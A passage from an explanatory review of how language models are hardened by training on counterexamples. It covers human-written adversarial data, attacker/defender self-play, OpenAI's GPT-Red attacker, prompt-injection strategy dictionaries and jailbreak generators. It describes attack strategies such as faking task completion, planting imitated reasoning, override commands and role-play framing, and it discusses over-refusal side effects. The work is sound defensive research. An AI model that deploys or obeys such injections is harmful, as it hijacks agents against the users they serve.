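| Whom the workers tried to fool | Statements that passed the check | Accuracy after training | Gain per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7,684 | 83.1% | 1.8 points |
| A fixed model | 7,102 | 84.6% | 2.2 points |
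| A retrained model | 6,911 | 85.8% | 2.4 points |

By this measure, statements aimed at the retrained model were about a third more sample-efficient than ordinary ones. More than half of that advantage came from having a model to fool at all, and the rest came from retraining it. Dataset size can't explain the result, since the best collection was also the smallest.

The adversarial statements cost about twice as much to collect, so on these averages the ordinary ones gave more accuracy per dollar. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial ones better value in the long run, because adding more ordinary statements eventually achieves little.

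The workers' behaviour shows how retraining the model helps. Workers who faced the retrained model fooled it less and less often, and they responded by writing more complex sentences. With the fixed model, workers' success rate and the complexity of their sentences stayed roughly constant.

The advantage didn't extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two other test sets for the same kind of task, all three versions did about as well as the model they had started from.

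### When fooling a model teaches less

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found in a randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, that adversarial data can do harm. They asked workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and mark the answers. They randomly assigned each worker either to fool one of two fixed models or to write without a model.

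From the questions aimed at one model, BERT, they built two training sets of 11,330 questions each. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, and the other was a random draw from the same writers, whether or not the questions had worked. A third set of the same size came from the workers without a model. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers after a different model, RoBERTa, had trained on each set:

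| Training questions | Adversarial test from an earlier study | Biomedical questions | SQuAD, a standard reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled BERT | 21.9% | 35.6% | 60.0% |
| Random draw from the same writers | 21.3% | 40.4% | 65.4% |
| Written without a model | 12.8% | 41.3% | 66.4% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on the adversarial test but worsened them on the others. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions, and on six of them the difference was more than ten points.

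The comparison between the first two rows is the more surprising, because it suggests that questions that fooled the model were less useful for training than random questions from people who were trying to fool it. Selecting failures distorts the mix of questions. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, and the validation set of questions that fooled it had only 50 beginning with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary set. Selection probably also picks out mislabelled questions, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail if the worker marked the wrong answer, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

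When Kaushik and colleagues added the model's original training data, training on adversarial questions matched training on ordinary ones on more of the datasets. A developer who trains on failures should therefore keep ordinary examples in the training data, in addition to checking the labels.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, and ordinary data also gave better results in the first rounds of the longer study. Neither study found a general benefit on material unlike what the workers had written about. Together, the results suggest that counterexamples to the current model become more useful once it has learned the ordinary cases, and that they mostly help on inputs similar to those under attack.

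### One model in both roles

A language model can attack quickly enough to produce new counterexamples at every training step. In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a single model plays both attacker and defender. One round works like this:

1. The program picks a plainly worded request, which is equally likely to be harmful or harmless.
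2. As the attacker, the model rewrites it. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious while remaining harmless. Half of the requests skip this step.
3. As the defender, the model answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal.
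5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on its scores in both roles.

If harmfulness and refusal are each worth one point, the scores for the main part of the game are:

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

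The harmless requests prevent the defender from doing well by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the original intent of each request, so that it can't turn every harmless request into a harmful one.

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

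Here $\pi_A$ is the attacker's strategy for choosing a prompt $x$, $\pi_D$ is the defender's strategy for choosing a response $y$, and $r$ is the judge's score. An unsafe response scores −1, and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. Under the theorem, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt at any Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

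The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some prompt gets an unsafe response at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, so the defender must already be scoring −1 on average. But the defender could do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, and this contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the judge is right about every response and that the attacker can send any prompt. If rules limit the attacker, the guarantee covers only attackers that follow those rules. Liu and colleagues also point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training will reach one. Unlike a mistake bound, it does not limit how many counterexamples the defender needs during training. It also does not guarantee that the model is useful, since a model that refuses everything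 is safe.

In practice, self-play made all five models that Liu and colleagues tested more robust. For Qwen-2.5 14B, they compared it with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. Both runs also included supervised training on ordinary conversations:

| Training | Success of disguised harmful requests | Success of "Do Anything Now" prompts | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered |
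|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed prompts | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

Training on the fixed set worked as well as self-play against "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. Self-play was clearly better on the disguised requests. The defender trained on fixed prompts quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its training data, as one would expect if those prompts had stopped being useful for training.

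Self-play used 50% more training samples. The attacker takes an additional turn on half of the requests, which would account for the whole increase, so the defender probably answered about as many requests in both runs. But Liu and colleagues didn't include a run in which a frozen attacker rewrites the requests, so their comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from training the attacker rather than just having one.

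The defence also transferred unevenly to adaptive attacks. On the 14B model, the success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for an attacker that keeps refining a single prompt, but only from 76% to 66% for one that plans a whole conversation.

Liu and colleagues also tried latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal states, on Llama-3.1 8B. It stopped almost all harmful answers, but the model went from answering 92.4% of harmless XSTest requests to answering 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, it answered about 95%. The model's private reasoning seems to help it keep answering harmless requests, since a version of self-play without that reasoning made Llama refuse nearly half of the suspicious-looking ones.

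### A stronger attacker and an unfamiliar attack

When attacker and defender start from scratch, the defender tends to win too easily, because resisting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Nearly every attack then fails, leaving both sides little to learn from. In the Microsoft study *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the attacker alone before training it against the defender. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses a separate model for each role and switches between updating the attacker and the defender every ten steps.

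Skipping the attacker's head start raised the average success rate of disguised harmful requests from 21.8% to 32.1%. This difference is uncertain because each version had only three runs and their results varied widely.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it a good attacker. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, whose refusals other researchers had removed, jailbroke GPT-4.1 on only 14.1% of requests with a single message. A Qwen model of similar size, trained as an attacker, succeeded on 72.5%.

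A larger attacker also produced a better defender. The table shows attack success rates against Qwen-2.5 7B after training with attackers of two sizes:

| Attacker in training | Direct harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | "Do Anything Now" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

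Doubling the attacker's size cut the success of disguised requests by a third but made almost no difference to the "Do Anything Now" prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is because their attacker had come to rely on a few framings (mode collapse), none of which resembled these prompts. AdvGame, a rival method that also trains two models but updates them differently, reduced the "Do Anything Now" success rate to 10.3%, so training attacker and defender together doesn't always produce this weakness.

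An online attacker finds only those of the defender's current weaknesses that it can exploit, so the defender can learn to resist all of its attacks and still be vulnerable to a different attacker's.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

By 2026, OpenAI had concluded that human testers could not produce enough varied attacks to train on. Eric Wallace, who also led the study with 20 rounds of human attackers, and his colleagues at the company trained GPT-5.5 into an attacking model called GPT-Red. They used about as much computation as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models, and they describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

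A run of that size needs a very large number of situations to attack. The team converted the ordinary tasks on which its models already train, such as researching a question on the web, handling email or editing code. The program pauses a task when the defender is about to read outside material and lets GPT-Red change one part of it. That part might be the body of an email, a region of a web page, a local file or an image. Each round has five steps:

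1. The program chooses a task, a defender, a place for the attack, and a goal such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original material. It tests drafts on the defender, reads the results and revises.
3. It submits one final attack, and the program discards the drafts. Automatic checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, for example by having the wrong format.
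4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Using ordinary tasks also means nobody has to write a correct response for each prompt injection, because the original task already has a way to score the result.

GPT-Red is rewarded when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender also has to complete its task, so if it simply stops working, both sides fail. In the jailbreak tasks, where the two sides compete over how harmful the answer is, additional filters stop GPT-Red from cheating. They reject prompts that only involve translating forbidden content they already contain, since the answer would give the user nothing new. They also reject prompts that no real user would plausibly write.

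In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few strategies, so the team trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including some that were robust to different kinds of attack. In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness.

Early in training, the attacks were crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, GPT-Red began to write text that imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender would treat the planted conclusions as its own. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was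 gaining general skill as well as adapting to its latest opponent.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI reran the scenarios of a 2025 prompt injection competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. Part of GPT-Red's advantage comes from being able to test drafts on the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test drafts and much better when it could.

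MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red still isn't good at attacks that use images or at attacks that take a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers manage easily. People also find attacks that it misses. OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red one of these and asks for all the variations, which is similar to writing variants of a known jailbreak for a filter to train on.

### Frozen attackers and trained ones

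OpenAI also ran the comparison that was missing from the Self-RedTeam experiments. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker:

- a frozen model that follows instructions to write attacks
- a frozen model that can also test its drafts on the defender and revise them
- an attacker that learns alongside the defender

The defender had to follow a high-priority rule, such as never revealing a PIN, while the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to make it break the rule. On held-out tests, the defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when it was trained against an attacker that was also learning.

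This result is the best evidence that language models benefit from an attacker that improves with them. All three defenders faced generated attacks, so having an attacker can't by itself explain the difference. If each training step used the same number of attacks, faster improvement also means higher sample efficiency. But the learning attacker's attacks fit the defender's current weaknesses and are probably also better in general, and the result doesn't separate these two advantages. One could test this by freezing the attacker at the end of training and training a new defender against it.

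The learning attacker also needs computation for its own training and for every draft it tests, so compute efficiency could fall while sample efficiency rises. Revising drafts does make good use of queries, though. In another of the paper's experiments, an attacker that tested and revised its drafts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

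OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 did not take part in this contest and learned from a very strong but fixed attacker. OpenAI updates the attacker mostly between models, and less advanced versions of GPT-Red supplied attacks for several earlier releases.

Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. A random split would have made the test too easy, since many attacks are probably similar. They also kept one dataset from each type of task out of training, as well as every task in one area, agentic coding. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks on these held-out sets, and up to 89% on the easiest.

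The stronger half of the attacks tests whether the model can resist harder attacks than those it trained on, and agentic coding tests it in a new setting. Neither is a clean test of an unseen strategy. The team split the attacks by strength, so the same strategy may appear in both halves.

In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked each recent OpenAI model in the scenarios of the 2025 competition, testing and revising its attacks. Less than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. This test is adaptive, but GPT-Red also supplied the training data. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition, though those attacks are static and were written for other models.

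The results for GPT-5.6 vary widely with the choice of attacks:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | below 4% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | below 23% |
| The held-out sets | from 11% to just under 50% |

The first figure is for attacks that arrive in the chat itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher rates for attacks that reached the model through tools and outside content. The third figure comes from MIT Technology Review, which adds that more than 90% of the same attacks worked on GPT-5. Some failures on the held-out sets are errors in labelling or scoring, so even a perfect model might not reach 100% resistance.

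OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities and tested specifically for over-refusal. The improvement over older models is too large for measurement error to explain. For example, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI didn't publish results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. The evidence that GPT-Red caused the improvement therefore comes partly from the smaller experiment with frozen and trained attackers.

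### The missing denominator

OpenAI has published how far attack success fell for GPT-5.6 but not how many counterexamples it took, so nobody outside the company can calculate the sample efficiency. On attacks that imitate reasoning, success fell by about 91 percentage points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. If all of this came from 1,000 attacks, each contributed about 0.09 points on average, or a thousandth of that if it took a million. The paper reports how many queries and tokens the attacker uses, which measures the effort needed to find a counterexample but not how much the defender learns from it.

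OpenAI's later documents also focus on effort and final results. For the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to keep searching after release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked, then ran new rounds with its latest attacking models. Using both old and new attacks is a sensible response to staleness, since old attacks can show whether a weakness has returned and new ones can reveal weaknesses nobody has found yet.

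GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. OpenAI also found that it responded more safely to difficult requests from real use and from human testers, and needlessly refused fewer harmless ones. Because these requests came from people, the results are better evidence of generalisation than another test against GPT-Red. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the added robustness, but we can't tell from comparing two finished models how much each counterexample contributed.

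Google and Anthropic also train their models on generated prompt injections. Microsoft's study varied the size of the attacker but not the number of attacks. No laboratory seems to have published a curve showing how a production model's robustness changes with the number of counterexamples.

Such a curve would not be hard to produce. A laboratory could take copies of one model and train each on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 attacks from one of three sources: a frozen attacker, an attacker trained against an older model, or one trained against the current model. It could then test every copy on human-written attacks that use a strategy none of the three sources produced. If the attacks aimed at the current model gave the best results at every training-set size, targeting the current model would have a benefit beyond the number of attacks it supplies.

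For a company that can generate attacks at will, sample efficiency may matter mainly because it reduces cost. It matters more for failures that an attacker like GPT-Red is unlikely to find, such as an agent misapplying a user's instruction when nobody is attacking it. Developers may see only a handful of these failures, and generating more prompt injections does not produce more examples of them.

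## Why the variety of counterexamples matters as well as their number

Even within prompt injection, generating more attacks may add few new attack strategies. A strategy is the trick that makes an attack work, such as telling an assistant that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun. Two attacks can use this trick and share almost no wording, because one asks for a bank transfer and the other for a confidential file. Thousands of differently worded attacks can therefore rely on only a few strategies.

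Varying the wording of examples helps. Peng and colleagues' filter learned far more from variants of a few jailbreaks than from repeated copies of them. But every attack in their test used one of the original strategies or a closely related one.

Here is an invented example of what can go wrong. Suppose that twelve strategies each break an unprotected assistant 60% of the time. Training on a few hundred examples of a strategy reduces its success rate to 3%, further examples of it add nothing, and the other strategies work as well as before. Developer A collects 7,000 attacks that use three of the strategies. Developer B collects 4,000 that use eight. If the next attacker picks a strategy at random, the attack success rates are

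$$A:\ \frac{3\times 3\%+9\times 60\%}{12}\approx 46\%\qquad\qquad B:\ \frac{8\times 3\%+4\times 60\%}{12}=22\%.$$

B's assistant is about half as vulnerable, although it was trained on 3,000 fewer attacks. B's collection is nearly five times as sample-efficient per attack, but both collections give the same improvement per strategy, 4.75 percentage points, so counting strategies is more useful here.

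An attacker who tries all twelve strategies once will still break B's assistant 98% of the time. Covering more strategies lowers the average success rate long before it stops a persistent attacker. Real strategies also overlap, so training on one may protect against others, but how much can only be measured by experiment.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the prompt injections collected from two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. Each attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1 8B, on 560 simulated office and household tasks. The researchers kept every injection that worked and trained the attacked model on the collection, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

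They then tested the models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate set of simulated tasks, with three attacks that hadn't supplied any training data. One attack was static, and the other two could revise an injection about 250 times. The table gives the highest of the three success rates:

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's successes | PISmith's successes | Worst case after RL-Hammer's | Worst case after PISmith's |
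|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 4,282 | 7,132 | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, supervised | 1,671 | 1,783 | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's collection was larger in all four settings but gave the weaker defence in three of them. The test was small, though. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that the biggest gap, in the first row, is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, while the others are one or two tasks. If the two defences in the first row were equally good and the 40 tasks independent, chance would produce a gap of eight or more about one time in twelve. The study is decent evidence that a larger collection needn't give a better defence, but weaker evidence that the smaller one was better.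 The rates are high because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already broken the unprotected Qwen model.

All the training made the agents less useful. Without any attack, the original Llama model completed 40% of 97 AgentDojo tasks. After reinforcement learning it completed 30% or 26%, depending on the collection, and after supervised fine-tuning only 15% or 16%. Qwen's completion rate fell from 62% to between 49% and 61%. Supervised fine-tuning gave a lower attack success rate than reinforcement learning in every comparison, but it also reduced usefulness more, so some of its robustness may come from agents doing less.

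### How attackers settle on a few strategies

He and colleagues attribute PISmith's poor result partly to mode collapse, in which an attacker drifts towards a few strategies and reuses them in new wording. Rewarding an attacker with a point for each success gives it no incentive to find a second trick once the first works on most tasks.

Both attackers had safeguards against this, but the safeguards were based on the text. RL-Hammer can earn a reward for writing injections that differ in their words or embeddings. Its developers found that it earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. PISmith gets a bonus for less predictable word choices, but the bonus shrinks once its attacks succeed often, which is when it has found a trick it can repeat.

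Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed the process through three training runs in which a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender learned together. The attacker earned its reward only for success. After each update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava calculated how much of their original spread remained:

$$\text{retention}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

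Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks written for request $b$ after $u$ updates. In two of the three runs, this spread first increased, to as much as 1.66 times its starting value. After 24 updates, it had fallen to between 60% and 64% of its starting value in all three. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt broke the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%.

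The strategies also changed, with attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rising from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The first and third runs kept nearly the same embedding spread (64% and 62%), but hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of the first attacker's final successes and only 32% of the third's, which were divided among four main strategies. The distance between embeddings is therefore a poor guide to how many strategies an attacker uses. The strategy labels are approximate, because a program assigned them by embedding and no person checked them.

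Part of the drop in spread comes from the attacks getting longer. Among attacks of similar length, spread fell by about 30%, compared with nearly 40% overall. Tava had no run with a frozen defender, so training the attacker and defender together may not be what narrowed the attacks. Tava also didn't test whether narrower attacks produced a weaker defender.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on individual tokens. One slightly increased the variety of attacks but was hard to tune. The other kept the attacker's word choices unpredictable but didn't change the strategy it used most. The researchers concluded that the reward has to take strategies into account. They also suggest training the attacker against a varied pool of defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

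An attacker can become more successful without its attacks becoming much less varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained attackers using prompts that each named a harmful goal and suggested a way to disguise it. Training raised the success rate on familiar kinds of goal from 34% to 85%, and the successful attacks were only slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. The more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more varied attacks, perhaps because the prompts kept supplying new ideas. Adding a reward for variety improved both success and variety in some runs, but other runs collapsed. The researchers didn't train a defender on the attacks.

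*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains the attacker with GFlowNet fine-tuning, whose objective is to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. The attacker can therefore keep using several good strategies, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacks with the highest reward. Models trained on the resulting attacks also resisted attackers trained by other reinforcement learning methods.

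### A dictionary of strategies

To reward new strategies, one needs a way to tell whether a strategy is new. He and colleagues took theirs from earlier work on jailbreaks, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* by Dabas and colleagues, and adapted it to prompt injection:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
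3. A program searches for 32 basic strategies such that a mixture of just a few of them approximates each explanation.
4. A language model names each basic strategy after the explanations that match it best.

The third step solves

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

where each column of $X$ is the embedding of one explanation, each column of $D$ is a basic strategy, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term measures the error of the approximation. The second penalises mixtures of many strategies, and $\alpha$ sets the size of that penalty. One strategy in the resulting dictionary pretends that the current task is finished. Another disguises the attacker's goal as an entry in the agent's own task list.

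The explainability score measures how well the dictionary accounts for a new attack. A program picks the five most relevant strategies, and a language model grades from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack, counting its critical components double. The grade is then rescaled to a score from 0 to 1. Suppose an attack has two critical components and a minor one, and the dictionary covers everything except one critical component. The coverage is 3 out of 5, which earns a grade of 2. The grader then takes off a point for the missing critical component, which leaves a grade of 1 and a score of 0. An attack that adds an essential new trick to a familiar one can therefore count as completely new.

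For several points in each attacker's training, He and colleagues built a dictionary from everything the attacker had found by then and used it to score the static attack from the test. The score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. The score for PISmith's collection stopped rising or fell after the first 50 training steps. This fits both attackers having run out of new strategies while their collections kept growing. But the scores cover only one family of unseen attacks, and nobody has checked the grader against human judgement.

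### Rewarding the attacker for a new strategy

The new attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an additional reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-\text{ES})$$

where success is 1 if the injection works and 0 otherwise, and ES is the explainability score. The multiplication means that the attacker earns nothing for nonsense, which would be new but wouldn't work. Every 25 steps the program rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the old strategies and adding attacks that scored below 0.5. Without the rebuilding, the attacker could find one new trick and repeat it for the rest of its training. Without the old strategies, it could go back to an earlier trick once the dictionary had forgotten it.

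This reward also helps when every attempt in a group succeeds, when the group-based method GRPO would otherwise provide no learning signal. Suppose the attacker makes six attempts at a task and all succeed. Five use a known strategy, with an explainability score of 1, and the sixth uses a new one, with a score of 0. The additional rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which give the new attack an advantage of 2.24 and each of the others −0.45. The method normalises each reward separately and gives the additional reward half the weight of the success reward, so the update still favours the new attack.

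Training on PIPETTE-Red's collection gave the lowest worst-case attack success rate in all four settings. The rate on Qwen was 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with supervised fine-tuning, and on Llama it was 10.0% and 5.0%. The explainability score of the unseen attack reached about 0.60 and 0.77, roughly two to three times the level for RL-Hammer. With supervised fine-tuning, the agents kept more of their usefulness than those trained on the other two collections, so they weren't safer merely because they did less.

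However, PIPETTE-Red's collection was also the largest, at 8,299 injections for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama. PIPETTE-Red attacked twelve tasks at each training step, while the other two attackers attacked only four, so it was exposed to a wider range of situations. Isolating the effect of the new reward would require running PIPETTE-Red without it and changing nothing else, but the paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time, cover only the defender's training.

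The complete defence adds two checks that the agent makes in its written reasoning. It looks for instructions in the material it has just read, and it confirms that each planned action serves the user's request. The training also scores individual tokens. The table shows what each part contributed on Qwen3-4B, using the same injections throughout:

| Training | Success of an unseen static attack | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack |
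|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Nearly all of the robustness to this attack came from an ordinary outcome reward and the collected injections. The other parts mostly made the agent more useful.

Adaptive attacks were harder to stop. The stronger of the two, a genetic search that keeps altering its most promising injections, had about 250 attempts at each of the 40 selected tasks:

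| Model | Before PIPETTE | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, already had some training to prioritise the user's instructions over text from tools. Qwen3.6 completed almost as many tasks as before when nobody attacked it (92.8%, down from 93.8%), but its completion rate under this attack fell from 97.5% to 90%. The attacker had only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might well do better. PIPETTE also collects all of its attacks from the original model, before any defensive training, so it can't find weaknesses that the training creates.

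### The same training with two sources of jailbreaks

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi and colleagues made a similar comparison for jailbreaks. Their attacker learned to reword harmful requests without seeing any known jailbreak. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed and convincing answer and one for keeping the original intent, so it couldn't succeed by asking for something harmless. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3.1 8B on this attacker's successes and another, in the same way, on jailbreaks from PAIR, an existing method in which a model keeps rewriting a request until it works.

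They tested both copies with five kinds of attack on two sets of 100 harmful requests. The harm score is 0 for a refusal and rises to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer. Averaged over the two sets, the scores were:

| Attack in the test | Original model | Trained on PAIR | Trained on CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Search over a tree of rewordings | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
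| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion techniques | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into languages with little training data | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training on CHASE's attacks cut the average harm score by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for training on PAIR's. These averages understate the difference in generalisation because they include PAIR itself, which only the PAIR-trained model had trained on. On the other four attacks, the reductions were about 51% for the CHASE-trained model and 9% for the PAIR-trained model.

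Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that earlier defences are brittle because they were trained on too narrow a range of attacks. But they didn't measure the variety of either collection of attacks, and they don't report how many PAIR attacks they used. Their own attacker ended up favouring fictional framings and role-play, which they say dominate the jailbreaks people use in practice. Its collection may therefore have worked because it covered the most common strategy thoroughly, rather than because it covered many strategies.

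The side effects fit this explanation. The model trained on CHASE's attacks answered 44.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and only 8% of those that sounded violent but were about games or fiction. But it refused none of 100 everyday instructions. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities.

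On one of the two request sets, the harm score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115. It also rose, to 0.124, in the model trained on PAIR's attacks, so the shared training method is a more likely cause than the choice of attacks. The scores remain low, but the increases show that training on some strategies can weaken resistance to others.

Two more rounds of attack and training raised the average reduction from 43.2% to 76.0%, but the reduction for translated requests hardly improved. Running the attacker for longer may not help against strategies it doesn't produce.

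### Choosing the hardest examples

A developer can also choose counterexamples by difficulty. A prompt that sometimes gets a harmful answer from a model and sometimes a safe one lies near the model's decision boundary. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran Llama-3 8B 64 times on each of 5,000 jailbreaks to find such prompts. The model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of them and always gave one to 5. For each of the remaining 2,388, which had mixed results, the researchers used one of the model's own safe answers as the training target.

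They then compared the half of these prompts that failed most often with a random half of the same size. Each prompt had the same target answer in both sets, so neither the number of examples nor the quality of the answers can explain a difference. They repeated everything on a 3B Llama model, and also tried mixing in an equal number of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks:

| Training set | Attack success, 8B | Harmless lookalikes refused, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Harmless lookalikes refused, 3B |
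|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half and harmless requests | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Hardest half and harmless requests | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |

Without the harmless requests, training on either half made the models refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak, and the difficulty of the prompts made little difference. With them, training on the hardest half reduced successful attacks by a further 35% to 50%. This may be because the models had little left to learn from the easier prompts. For 39% of the easier half, the 8B model had given a harmful answer only once in 64 attempts, so it was already very likely to answer safely.

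But the hardest half also caused more refusals of harmless requests. On the 8B model, it prevented 2.8 more successful attacks per 100 than the random half did, and caused 19 more refusals per 100 harmless requests. If attacks and harmless requests are equally common, that is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least about seven times as bad as a needless refusal. For the 3B model, the threshold is about four times.

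Youden's $J$, which weights the two errors equally, falls with training. If every safe response to a jailbreak counts as a refusal, the original 8B model has a $J$ of 0.66. Training on the random half with harmless requests lowers it to 0.62, and training on the hardest half with harmless requests lowers it to 0.46. Selecting for difficulty therefore seems to have made the models more cautious without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

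The "hardest" prompts here are those that failed most often, which aren't necessarily those closest to the boundary. Failure rates in the hardest half ranged from about 9% to nearly 100%. Gupta and colleagues didn't test a selection centred on a 50% failure rate, which might give different results.

### What the experiments kept the same

None of these experiments has isolated the variety of strategies:

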